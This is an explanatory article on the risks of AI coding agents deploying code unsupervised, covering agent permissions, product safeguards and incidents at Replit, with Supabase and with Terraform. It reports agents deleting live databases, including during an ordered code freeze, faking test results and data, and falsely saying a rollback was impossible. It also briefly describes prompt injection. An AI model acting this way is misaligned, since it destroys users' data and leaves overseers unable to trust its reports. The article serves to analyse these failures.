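# AI coding agents and the risks of unsupervised code deployment

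## How coding agents work and what they can reach

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and runs actions on a software project. It can edit files, run commands, test the result and, in many set-ups, release it to users. Well-known examples are Cursor, Claude Code, Devin and Replit Agent. Earlier AI tools for programmers only suggested code. GitHub Copilot suggested whole functions as a programmer typed, and ChatGPT, from late 2022, answered requests with code that someone had to copy, run and correct. An agent also runs and corrects the code itself, so a mistake can delete a file, change a setting or take down a website.

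In 2025 and 2026, some of these mistakes erased live databases at several companies. How much harm a mistake does depends partly on the quality of the model, but also on what the program around the model can reach, whose permissions it uses, and whether a person reviews its actions before it takes them.

### The loop

Most of these products share a design, which *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, breaks into parts. A person types a goal in ordinary language. The host application (the editor or website that runs the agent) then assembles the text the model will read: the request, the earlier conversation, any standing instruction files in the project, and whatever source files, settings or error messages look relevant. A large project contains more text than a model can read at once, so the host searches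 for the pieces that seem to matter and leaves out the rest.

The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The host carries out the action and adds the output to the text. The model reads the longer text and produces the next call. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the host stops to ask the person something.

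The model produces text and has no direct access to the disk or the network. The host acts on that text with whatever permissions the host has. A safeguard can therefore sit between the model and the host, and without one, the host runs the model's mistaken commands.

Most of the benefit comes from using the output of each action to choose the next. If a test fails, the error message is added to the text the model reads, and the model tries again. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that the same model gives better answers inside such a loop because it corrects errors before the user sees them. But comments in files and sentences on web pages also enter the text, so an attacker can plant one that the model treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection.

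### "Fix the search page and put it live"

Suppose the owner of a small online shop types that sentence to an agent. A careful company keeps three copies of its software: development, where programmers write and try out code; staging, where they test changes before release; and production, the live system that customers use. Deployment means putting new or changed software into production. A small shop may well have no staging copy, and perhaps only one database. To do the whole job, the agent needs terminal access (the ability to run text commands), browser access, and permission to deploy.

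The agent first searches the project for the code of the search page, opens that file, and probably opens the settings that hold the address of the product database. The database password is often on the next line. Reading changes nothing on the disk, but whatever the agent reads is sent to the model and, if the model is commercial, to the company that runs it.

The fault is a misspelled column name, and the agent edits one line. An agent that can edit that line can usually edit every file in the project. It could also rewrite a test so that it passes, or change the infrastructure-as-code files, which describe the shop's servers and databases and which a tool can use to create or destroy them. Errors at this step are the easiest to undo, provided the project uses version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of each file, but only those someone has saved to it.

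The agent then runs commands in the terminal to install a missing package, start a private copy of the shop and run the tests. A command usually has all the rights of the person logged in, so an agent that can run the tests can also delete personal files or send instructions to the company that hosts the shop. Installing a package brings in code written by strangers, some of which may run immediately. If the shop has only one database, a command meant to reset the test data also erases the live shop's data.

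To check the repair, the agent opens the search page in a browser, types a product name and checks the results. The danger depends almost entirely on which browser it uses. A fresh browser gives the agent the same access as any visitor. The owner's browser is still signed in to the hosting account, the payment service and email, so an agent that controls it can read and click there as the owner.

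The agent then puts the change live. It may call the hosting company's command-line tool, or send the code to a shared repository where a release pipeline (the automated steps that test, build and publish software) takes over. From this point, errors can affect customers. Deployment can also alter the structure of the live database, and removing a column deletes the data in it. Goel (2026) notes in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that pipelines tend to have more permissions than the agents that trigger them. An agent confined to a closed container may still write a script that the pipeline later runs with production passwords.

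Losing data is more serious than deploying bad code, because the owner can usually restore the previous version of the code but can recover lost data only from a backup. The owner's instruction didn't call for deleting anything, but at nearly every step the permissions the agent needed for the work also allowed deletion.

### How credentials come within reach

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that a request is allowed. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. For example, a token might only allow reading a single table, or it might allow deleting every server in the account. A working programmer's computer has credentials in several places.

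- Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers commonly use them to pass a database password to an application without writing it into the code.
- Configuration files hold the same sort of secret as plain text, inside the project folder or in the user's home directory.
- Command-line tools for cloud services save a token when the user first signs in, and later commands use it without asking again.
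- Browsers store session data that keeps the user signed in to websites, sometimes for weeks.

An agent can reach all of these without breaking in, because operating systems attach rights to user accounts. An editor runs under the account of the developer who starts it. Any command the editor starts runs under that account too, and normally receives a copy of the editor's environment variables. Unless someone has set up a separate account or sandbox for the agent, the operating system can't distinguish it from the developer. The service receiving a request checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, and a program's request looks just like a person's. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program picks up from its surroundings without anybody having granted them for the task. Vyskočil and colleagues write that an agent on a personal laptop has the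 user's own access, including secrets and logins.

Makers deliberately build in some of this inheritance because agents are of little use without it. In Devin Desktop, the editor formerly named Windsurf, the agent's dedicated terminal loads the user's shell configuration, which gives the agent access to the environment variables set there, according to Cognition's terminal documentation. Agents can also gain rights through a connected service. Replit (2026) writes in its July 24 release notes that once a user links the messaging service Slack, Replit Agent can send messages as the user and read the private conversations that the user can read.

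Goel, who works at Microsoft, built a small test agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios without safeguards. In one scenario, reading and writing files would have been enough, but the agent used the command line in 40% of runs. In another, secrets were stored in environment variables, and the agent accessed them in all ten runs. These results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Goel designed the scenarios to contain the hazard and ran each only ten times. They do suggest that an agent may well access credentials that are left exposed.

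The remedy in principle is least privilege, the old rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. It is awkward to apply to coding agents, partly because nobody knows beforehand which commands a repair will need. Vyskočil and colleagues describe an especially odd case. The agent software needs a key to talk to the model's provider, but an agent under hostile influence might leak it, so the key has to stay hidden from the program that uses it. Docker, which makes software containers, does roughly this for Cursor by having a proxy outside the sandbox handle the sign-in, so the credential never enters the sandbox.

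### Cursor, Windsurf and Replit Agent

Makers limit coding agents mainly through approval prompts and sandboxes. An approval prompt is a request for a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Auto-approval is a setting that lets some or all actions run without a prompt. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and services a program can reach. The two controls are separate, and products combine them differently. Docker's sandbox for Cursor, for example, runs the agent without approval prompts by default and relies on the sandbox's limits instead.

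Cursor is a code editor that runs on the user's own machine. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor's default approval setting has been "Auto-review" since May 29, 2026. According to *Run Modes*, Cursor's documentation page on approvals, commands on the user's list of trusted actions run immediately. Other terminal commands run in a sandbox where possible, with write access to the project and network access to a built-in list of sites such as package libraries. Actions that cannot run there go to a classifier, a small separate AI model that assesses whether they look safe. Cursor says the classifier also considers how well the command matches the user's request. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another way or ask the person. If the classifier allows the action, it can run before any person has seen it. Cursor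 warns that the classifier can make mistakes, both by allowing unsafe actions and by blocking safe ones.

Users can choose a stricter mode, in which only listed actions run without approval, or "Run Everything", which has neither a sandbox nor a classifier. The menu no longer offers new users the option of being asked every time, so they can get the same effect only by choosing the list mode and leaving the list empty. Reading is less restricted than writing. By default the agent may read files outside the project without approval, and the setting that makes it ask has existed only since October 1, 2026. Separate protections can require approval for browser use, file deletion and changes outside the project. These settings apply to agents on the user's machine. Cursor's cloud agents run on their own machines and never ask for approval.

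Windsurf, an editor owned by Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, became Devin Desktop on June 2, 2026, with the same features, according to Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ*. It too runs on the user's machine, though Real Python's *Devin Desktop* describes a main screen that tracks both local and cloud agents. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* explains that a new local agent, Devin Local, replaced Windsurf's earlier one, Cascade. If none of the user's rules covers a command, the session's mode determines whether it runs. "Code" asks first, "Smart" lets a fast model approve commands it judges safe, and "Bypass Permissions" runs the command unless the user's organisation forbids it. Cognition's terminal page does not name a default mode. The older Windsurf plugin still has a "Turbo" level that always runs terminal commands and browser controls unless they are on a list of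 forbidden ones, according to Cognition's documentation.

Replit Agent runs on a hosted platform that holds the code, the database and the live site, so the user needs no editor or server. Its maker is Replit, whose chief executive is Amjad Masad (Forlini, August 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). Replit promises new users that they can go from a description to a published app with no technical knowledge. An agent on such a platform has less access to the user's personal files than one running on the user's computer, but much more direct access to customers' data.

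Replit's main safeguard for that data is to give each app a development database, which the agent may change, and a production database, which it may not. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to production, after checking for possible data loss and asking for approval. If the user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, the data in it is lost. If the user removes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days. These rules cover only the database that Replit manages. An app can instead use an outside database through a connection stored among the project's secrets, which the agent can inspect, and the credential then determines what the agent can do. The separation matters to Replit in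 particular because in July 2025 its agent deleted a customer's live database against explicit instructions.

Replit's agent asks for approval less often than Cursor's. If the user asks to approve a plan first, the agent waits for that approval and then builds. Changes from background tasks wait by default for the user to review and apply them, though Replit also offers a setting that applies them automatically. Replit calls deployment "publishing". Users can request it in the chat, and according to Replit, the agent then prepares the release or directs them to the required confirmation. Publishing then goes through five stages, including a security scan, and Replit's *After you publish* gives the usual time as a minute or two. A wrong line in the code for the shop owner's broken search page could therefore reach customers in about that time.

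### Vibe coding and why people hand over so much

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described talking to an AI editor, accepting every change and no longer reading the diffs, which show the lines an edit would alter. He sent error messages back to the model without comment. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", which he thought was not too bad for "throwaway weekend projects".

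Vibe coding soon spread beyond weekend projects, and the term took on a wider meaning. By the time Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025, many people used it for any programming done by conversing with an AI. Jha and colleagues adopt this wider sense, in which people may review the code thoroughly or not at all. It covers professionals who run agents in their editors and terminals, and people who have never written a program and build whole apps on sites such as Replit. A professional can also be close to a beginner in an unfamiliar language. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, let an AI write most of a visualisation tool for a hobby project, saying he had limited knowledge of the programming language Python.

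For discussing unsupervised deployment, "vibe coding" is most useful in its original sense of building software by describing it and accepting the AI's code with little or no reading. A professional who reads every change before publishing it is doing something quite different from a shop owner who cannot read code. A professional who has stopped reading the changes is in much the same position as the shop owner, but usually holds more powerful credentials.

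People have good reasons to let agents run without interruption. Vyskočil and colleagues warn about the dangers, yet they title one section of their paper with a demand for unrestricted agents. An agent that compiles, tests and repairs code without stopping saves its user many prompts, and one user can set several agents to work on different tasks. Having to confirm each step makes the user a messenger again, as with older chatbots. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give in and choose "allow all" sooner or later. They base this on experience, not a count, but a busy person is unlikely to read the two-hundredth prompt of the day as closely as the first.

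In November, Replit (2026) introduced Missions, which lets customers delegate work on a larger scale. A customer sets a goal, a budget and boundaries, and a large group of agents plans, builds and tests software to meet the goal. In the company's own example, agents built a system for monitoring applications in two days within a budget of $3,000. A customer can also set a goal such as winning ten paying business clients and let the agents choose how to pursue it.

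Funding and revenue give some idea of how widely such tools have spread. Rojas (2026), in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*, reports that Cognition raised more than $3 billion in early December 2026 at three times its May valuation, and that its annualised revenue has passed $1.4 billion. The start-up investor Y Combinator reported in March 2025 that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its winter intake. Nolan (2026), in *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges*, describes companies with more AI-written code than their testing systems can handle. These figures don't measure how much code is deployed without review, because revenue comes from both careful and careless customers, and a start-up may have an AI write nearly all its code and still review every line.

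### Six levels of autonomy

Jha and colleagues compare such different uses by defining six levels of autonomy, based partly on the levels for self-driving cars. The levels differ in what the agent may do without permission and what a person must approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person approves | How far an error can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 Autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
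| L1 Guided generation | Writes pieces of code on request | Whether to copy each piece into the project | The piece the developer adopts |
| L2 Multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes | The project's code, after acceptance |
| L3 Tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests, installations and outside tools | Single commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, the build server and connected services |
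| L4 Autonomous agent | Plans, builds, tests and submits work without step-by-step approval | The finished result | Shared infrastructure and production |
| L5 Self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement tasks on its own | The governing policies, and exceptions | Anything the policy allows |

Two thresholds stand out. At L3, the agent starts executing actions, so a flaw can damage a machine before anyone has accepted any code. At L4, the person sees only the outcome, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

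A level describes how a tool is used, so one tool can be at several levels. Cursor is at L2 when the user approves each edit and it runs nothing, at L3 when it asks before running commands, and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud. Its default setting is between L3 and L4, because another model answers many of the questions a person would answer at L3. Replit Agent looks like L4 when it builds an app from a description and leaves the user to publish it. According to Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, Replit added a Monitoring Agent in October 2026 that can respond to alerts from a live app and attempt a repair by itself, and can also publish the repair if the user turns this on. That comes close to L5, and Replit's users may not be able to read the repair.

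The last column of the table gives the typical reach at each level, not a limit. Actual reach depends on the agent's credentials. An L4 agent in a sealed container with no passwords can damage little beyond its own work, while an L3 agent on a laptop with an unrestricted cloud token can reach production with one approved command. The approval column is also only a rough guide, because an L3 agent is effectively at L4 if the developer clicks "yes" on every prompt.

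## Replit Agent deletes a live database during a code freeze (July 2025)

Jason Lemkin is a venture investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software founders. In July 2025 he tried to build a commercial app on Replit by vibe coding, and posted about it on X as he went. On the ninth day he found that Replit Agent had emptied the app's live database during a code freeze he had ordered.

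### Nine days of building

The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes Fast Company. Lemkin built the whole app on Replit and kept its data in Replit's own database. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

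At first he was delighted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his July 12 blog post about building a prototype in a few hours, and a later post calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, at least since childhood. In three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

On the eighth day, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code. In a video, he said it had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people. If his account is right, he could no longer rely on the agent's reports to tell whether the app worked.

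Lemkin had also put the project under a "code and action freeze". In a code freeze, a team stops changing its software for a time. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent later repeated his directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by his company SaaStr, counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register reports the eleven warnings alongside the video about fictional people, so it isn't quite clear what they forbade. Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

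On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not bring the data back. This was wrong, and on July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune writes that he recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

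The wrong answer could have done more harm than the deletion. SaaStr writes that the answer nearly prevented the recovery, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes.

Lemkin kept building. On July 20 he tried to impose another code freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

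### What Replit confirmed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that same day. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That may explain the wrong answer about rollback. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

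Masad acknowledged the complaints about code freezes too. The press reports don't quote him on the number of records, the eleven warnings or the faked test results, so those claims rest on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The app was live and Masad himself used the word "production", though The Stack doubts that the word fits what looked like a quickly built pet project.

### The agent's "confession"

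The most quoted lines in the story came from the agent. Lemkin asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, called the deletion a catastrophic failure and said it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. When he asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it answered 95.

Such a confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model produces an apology the same way it produces code, by continuing the text it is given, and here that text included a question that already said what the agent had done wrong. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, says that a model predicts what "sounds right". The session's record may still contain the commands and their output, so the agent can be right about what it ran, and anyone with the record can check. But the record can't confirm that the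 agent panicked, and there is little reason to think a model can accurately report the computation that led it to choose a command.

The agent's own statements were also unreliable. It was wrong about the rollback, and Lemkin had caught it inventing results the day before. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", although the project was nine days old.

Even so, other accounts soon gave the panic as the cause. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when it saw empty query results and then ran destructive commands. The empty results could be a real clue, since an agent that finds no data where it expects some might try to rebuild the tables, but testing that guess would require the full sequence of commands. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* raises the same reservation about a later deletion at the start-up PocketOS, where the founder's account also relies on the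 agent's explanation of itself. Researchers have since recreated the Replit incident under controlled conditions, which is a far better way to look for a cause than questioning the agent.

### One database and a freeze that existed only as text

A shared database is the better-supported explanation. Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and for live customer data, so any command the agent ran to test or repair the data while building ran on the real records. Lemkin hadn't realised this. SaaStr writes that "we never thought" the development and live databases would be the same.

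Other users had noticed the problem before the change. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a newcomer worries that the next release will overwrite live data. A reply says that separate databases would be ideal but that Replit does not directly allow them, and suggests workarounds. However, a Replit spokesperson said in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that separation had been possible, but that the developer had to set it up by hand. Replit was advertising to people with no coding skills, and few of them would have known to do that.

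Lemkin's code freeze was also weak, because it was only an instruction in a chat, and no rule in the host or the database enforced it. A software company can enforce a freeze by withdrawing permissions, so that the code repository rejects new changes and the database account is read-only. A programmer who forgets about the freeze then gets an error message. Writing the instruction in capitals changed the model's input but left the agent's permissions the same.

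Telling a model not to do something makes the action less likely, but nobody can say beforehand by how much. An enforced limit outside the model, such as a read-only password, blocks the action whatever the model outputs. Lemkin could only give instructions. He couldn't even discuss the project safely during the freeze, because Replit had no planning-only mode at the time and every question went to an agent that could make changes.

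### What Replit changed, and how it stands in 2026

According to Tessl, Replit launched separate development and live databases on the Monday after Masad's post, at first as a beta for new apps. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how developers had to move changes from the development database to the live one by hand in that version. Existing apps had to wait. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user is alarmed to find real customers' data under the new label "Development Database" and can't see a production database. Another user explains that Replit has changed the label first and will split the data later.

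Some apps continued to share databases until June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, when Replit shut those databases down. Under the older database system, a user who copied an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data.

The spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the agent now "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". Replit's documentation still has that rule in 2026. Publishing carries structural changes over to the production database, and users can also test these changes on a temporary copy before approving them.

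The databases stay separate even when the agent misunderstands the setup. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes trying for months to make the agent remember that the two databases are separate. This is one person's complaint, and the confusion was a nuisance that put data in the wrong database. With a single shared database, a similar confusion could have damaged live records.

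Replit took longer to add the planning-only mode and has changed it more since. It introduced Plan mode on September 5, 2025. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, users picked it from a menu, and the agent could then answer questions and draw up task lists but couldn't change code or data until the user clicked "Start building". SaaStr had doubted in advance that such a mode would enforce a freeze, and it did depend on the user staying in it. According to Replit's *Plan vs Build mode*, users no longer need a separate mode. They ask for a plan in plain language, and say so explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. On that description, a user who wants the agent to leave the code alone again relies on a request to the model, as Lemkin did. The stakes are lower than in 2025 because the agent's changes go to the development copy.

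Replit also had to extend its restore tools. Rollback probably saved Lemkin's records because they were in the same database the agent was developing on. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback now returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier point, but never changes the production database, which has its own history. By default, users can restore the production database to any second of the past seven days, though they can shorten that period to six hours or turn it off. Paying customers can add daily backups. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so that it would describe these options correctly, but this works only if the model uses what it reads.

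### Product fault or model fault

Masad replied that the platform should have made the deletion impossible, and many people in the industry agree with the general point. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such deletions tool failures, because database tools have for decades relied on users to know what is dangerous. Madden leads the engineering team behind Prisma, a widely used database tool. A separate database would have prevented the July 2025 deletion even with a bad model, whereas a more reliable model would only have made it less likely.

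The Stack is more critical of Lemkin, who believed the agent's answer about rollback without reading the manual. He partly accepts this criticism, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. But Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding", and a customer attracted by that claim could reasonably expect Replit to keep tests separate from live data.

The design explains the deletion well, but it only partly explains the wrong answer about rollback and does not explain the invented test results. Both errors are mostly failures of the model, and separate databases do not prevent them. A user who is falsely told that the tests passed may still publish broken code to every customer. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health-technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that this kind of unreliability affects all models and all the companies that sell agents.

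### The same kind of accident on Supabase, July 2026

A year later, a developer working on a personal website lost a live database while using a much newer model without Replit's separation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the loss to July 28, 2026. The developer described the loss on Reddit, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. The developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in a mode called Ultracode, directly to the live database, which was hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Within ten minutes it had wiped all 22 tables.

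The agent was using Prisma, which can work out a database change by replaying the project's earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. It usually creates this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so someone has to supply an address. The agent supplied the live database's address, and Prisma emptied that database and began to rebuild its structure from an outdated set of files. This deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables were missing entirely because the old files did not include them.

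Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The reported command shows only that it put the live address where a test address belonged, and its reason for doing so is as uncertain as the Replit agent's "panic". It behaved better afterwards, stopping to check for damage and telling the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other copies supplied most of the lost content, but the developer still had to rebuild the site.

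The agent was doing the repair it had permission to do when it made a mistake with a command that looked like planning. The reports mention no freeze and no order that it disobeyed. The incident shows that newer models still make such mistakes, though one incident can't show whether they make them less often. The problem isn't confined to one company's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports losing an entire Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's login.

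Replit's remedy would have helped the developer if the agent had held a password only for a development copy, because the same mistake would then have emptied the copy instead of the live database. But the remedy does not cover Replit apps that keep their data with Supabase, so much the same accident could happen to them. The spokesperson warned in 2025 that developers must set their own permissions on any outside system they connect.

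Recent versions of Prisma's older software block the most destructive commands from any agent they detect until a person approves them. The new version, Prisma 8, has no shadow database or reset command, and it won't run a migration (a planned change of structure) on a database that isn't in the expected starting state. Madden was promoting Prisma 8, but his argument against relying on warnings is persuasive. The error message that blocks a command often names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task uses it. He describes a request to change a single field that ended with 87 tables deleted because a settings file pointed to the production database.

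He also concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. He thinks it is better to keep those credentials away from the agent, and Prisma plans a service that would run migrations remotely so that neither the agent nor the developer needs the credentials.

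## Claude Code destroys a course platform's infrastructure with Terraform (February 2026)

Jason Lemkin did not know how Replit stored his data. Alexey Grigorev, who lost a live database to a coding agent seven months later, teaches the tool that deleted it. He founded DataTalks.Club, an online community whose courses on data and machine-learning engineering have drawn more than 100,000 people, and the courses cover Terraform. On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code used Terraform to destroy the servers, network and database of the platform where his students submit their work. The details come from Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and from a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

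### Plan, apply, destroy and the state file

HashiCorp's Terraform is an infrastructure-as-code tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. The user writes a configuration file listing what should exist, such as a network, two servers and a database, and Terraform sends the cloud provider the necessary requests. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes three main commands.

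- Plan compares the configuration with what already exists and lists the changes needed to make them match. It changes nothing.
- Apply makes a fresh plan, shows it, asks for confirmation and then carries it out.
- Destroy removes everything Terraform manages from the current folder. It has the same effect as deleting every entry from the configuration and then running apply, and it also asks for confirmation.

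All three depend on the state file, which records which real object each configuration entry refers to. For example, it links the entry "course database" to a specific database in the user's cloud account. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and used labels on the cloud objects instead, but some objects and some cloud providers don't support labels.

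If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of what it built, so it plans to build everything again while the originals are still running. If someone puts a different state file in the folder, the destroy command deletes the resources listed in that file instead. By default the file is stored in the project folder on one person's computer, but HashiCorp recommends that teams keep it in shared remote storage.

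### From a missing file to a deleted platform

Grigorev was moving the website of AI Shipping Labs, a community he was building, to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The DataTalks.Club course platform already ran on AWS and was managed with Terraform. He decided to add the new site to the same Terraform setup so the two could share a private network and the secured machine he uses to log in to it. Claude advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

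Grigorev started work at about ten in the evening on a new laptop. The Terraform state file was still on his old computer, though he assumed he had stored it online. When Claude ran the plan, it listed about a hundred resources to create, where he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was taking in the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much, and Claude answered that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. By then Claude had created some duplicate resources.

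If he had followed Claude's advice, the missing file would probably have done no harm, because a new project is supposed to start with an empty state.

Grigorev next asked Claude to find the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including the real state file, from the old computer. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the archived one.

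The agent then proposed to finish the cleanup with terraform destroy. According to the post-mortem, it said that it could not complete the deletion the other way and that, because Terraform had created the resources, removing them with Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". In the interview, Grigorev recalls only that the agent called deleting the resources one by one boring. The command would have been safe with the state file from earlier in the evening, but the file now in the folder listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and servers. That file presumably had no record of the duplicates, so the command may well have missed any that were left.

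*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the trouble, but it directly caused only some duplicate infrastructure. The platform was lost because the real state file was restored before the cleanup was finished. Terraform users should restore a missing state file, and removing duplicates with the tool that created them is also sensible, but the two steps were dangerous in that order only.

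### Why a person watching did not stop it

Grigorev saw the agent propose the destroy command and let it run. He considered the agent's reason rather than approving out of habit, and found it logical because he too assumed that the state file listed only the new resources. The proposal didn't mention that the file had changed, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

Terraform normally lists everything it is about to delete before asking for confirmation, and HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains how to preview that list without deleting anything. Seeing the course database on the list would probably have alarmed him, as the hundred resources had earlier. But his timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, and according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, that option skips the confirmation.

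Grigorev might not have seen the confirmation prompt anyway. Terraform's prompt appears in the terminal, which the agent was using that night. In the discussion of *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) on the forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that agents can answer such prompts themselves. Claude Code's own prompts were also turned off, so the only remaining check was that Grigorev could read the agent's messages and interrupt it.

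Another commenter in dsr12's thread argued that the biggest danger of agents is that they act just as readily when their supervisor isn't qualified to judge the action. This applies to many of Replit's customers but doesn't fit Grigorev very well. He says he would never have made this mistake by hand, because he knows what a destroy command does once the real state file is in place. He missed that it was in place because the agent was handling the files. To catch this kind of error, the person approving a command needs to see what it will affect, worked out from the current files. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute because it can rest on the same mistake the person has made.

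### Backups that went with the database

Grigorev wasn't worried when he found the site down at about eleven, because AWS backed up the database every night at two. But he found no backups in his account. The event log showed that AWS had made the latest one, but clicking on it didn't open anything.

When a user deletes a database in RDS, AWS's managed database service, the default is to remove its automated backups immediately, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Snapshots (saved copies) that the user made by hand survive. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, which argues for keeping the backups, notes that Terraform has the same default. Grigorev's nightly backups would have helped him after a faulty update that corrupted his records, but they gave him almost no protection against someone deleting the database itself. He had also never tested the full process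 of restoring a database from a backup.

Grigorev's AWS support plan didn't let him report a technical problem, so around midnight he bought a higher one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see. After a long call and an internal escalation, AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. The database contained two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and the table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, Grigorev began planning how to continue the current data engineering course without its records, but the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

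People disagree about how lucky Grigorev was to get his data back. A former AWS employee wrote on Hacker News that the company was, by design, almost never able to recover deleted customer data, because customers need to know that deleted data is gone. The commenter guessed that support had just found the final snapshot that AWS takes by default before deleting a database. Grigorev's account suggests otherwise, because he writes that the request told AWS to delete everything. Other customers may also be able to recover deleted databases, though AWS doesn't promise it. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* now tells customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

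### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS, and each addresses a different link in the chain.

| Change | What it would have prevented | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State file in online storage | The empty state on the new laptop, and so the duplicates and the archive | A destroy command using the correct file still covers everything in it |
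| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Work on one site deleting the other through Terraform | Both sites are still in one AWS account |
| Deletion protection in Terraform and AWS | The deletion of the database | Someone with enough access can switch it off |
| Backups independent of Terraform and the database | The loss of every visible backup along with the database | Someone with enough access can delete these too |
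| Daily restore test | Finding out during an outage that a backup is missing or unusable | The test runs only a simple query and could miss damaged records |
| Terraform commands run by hand | The agent applying or destroying anything before he has read the plan | He can misread a plan |

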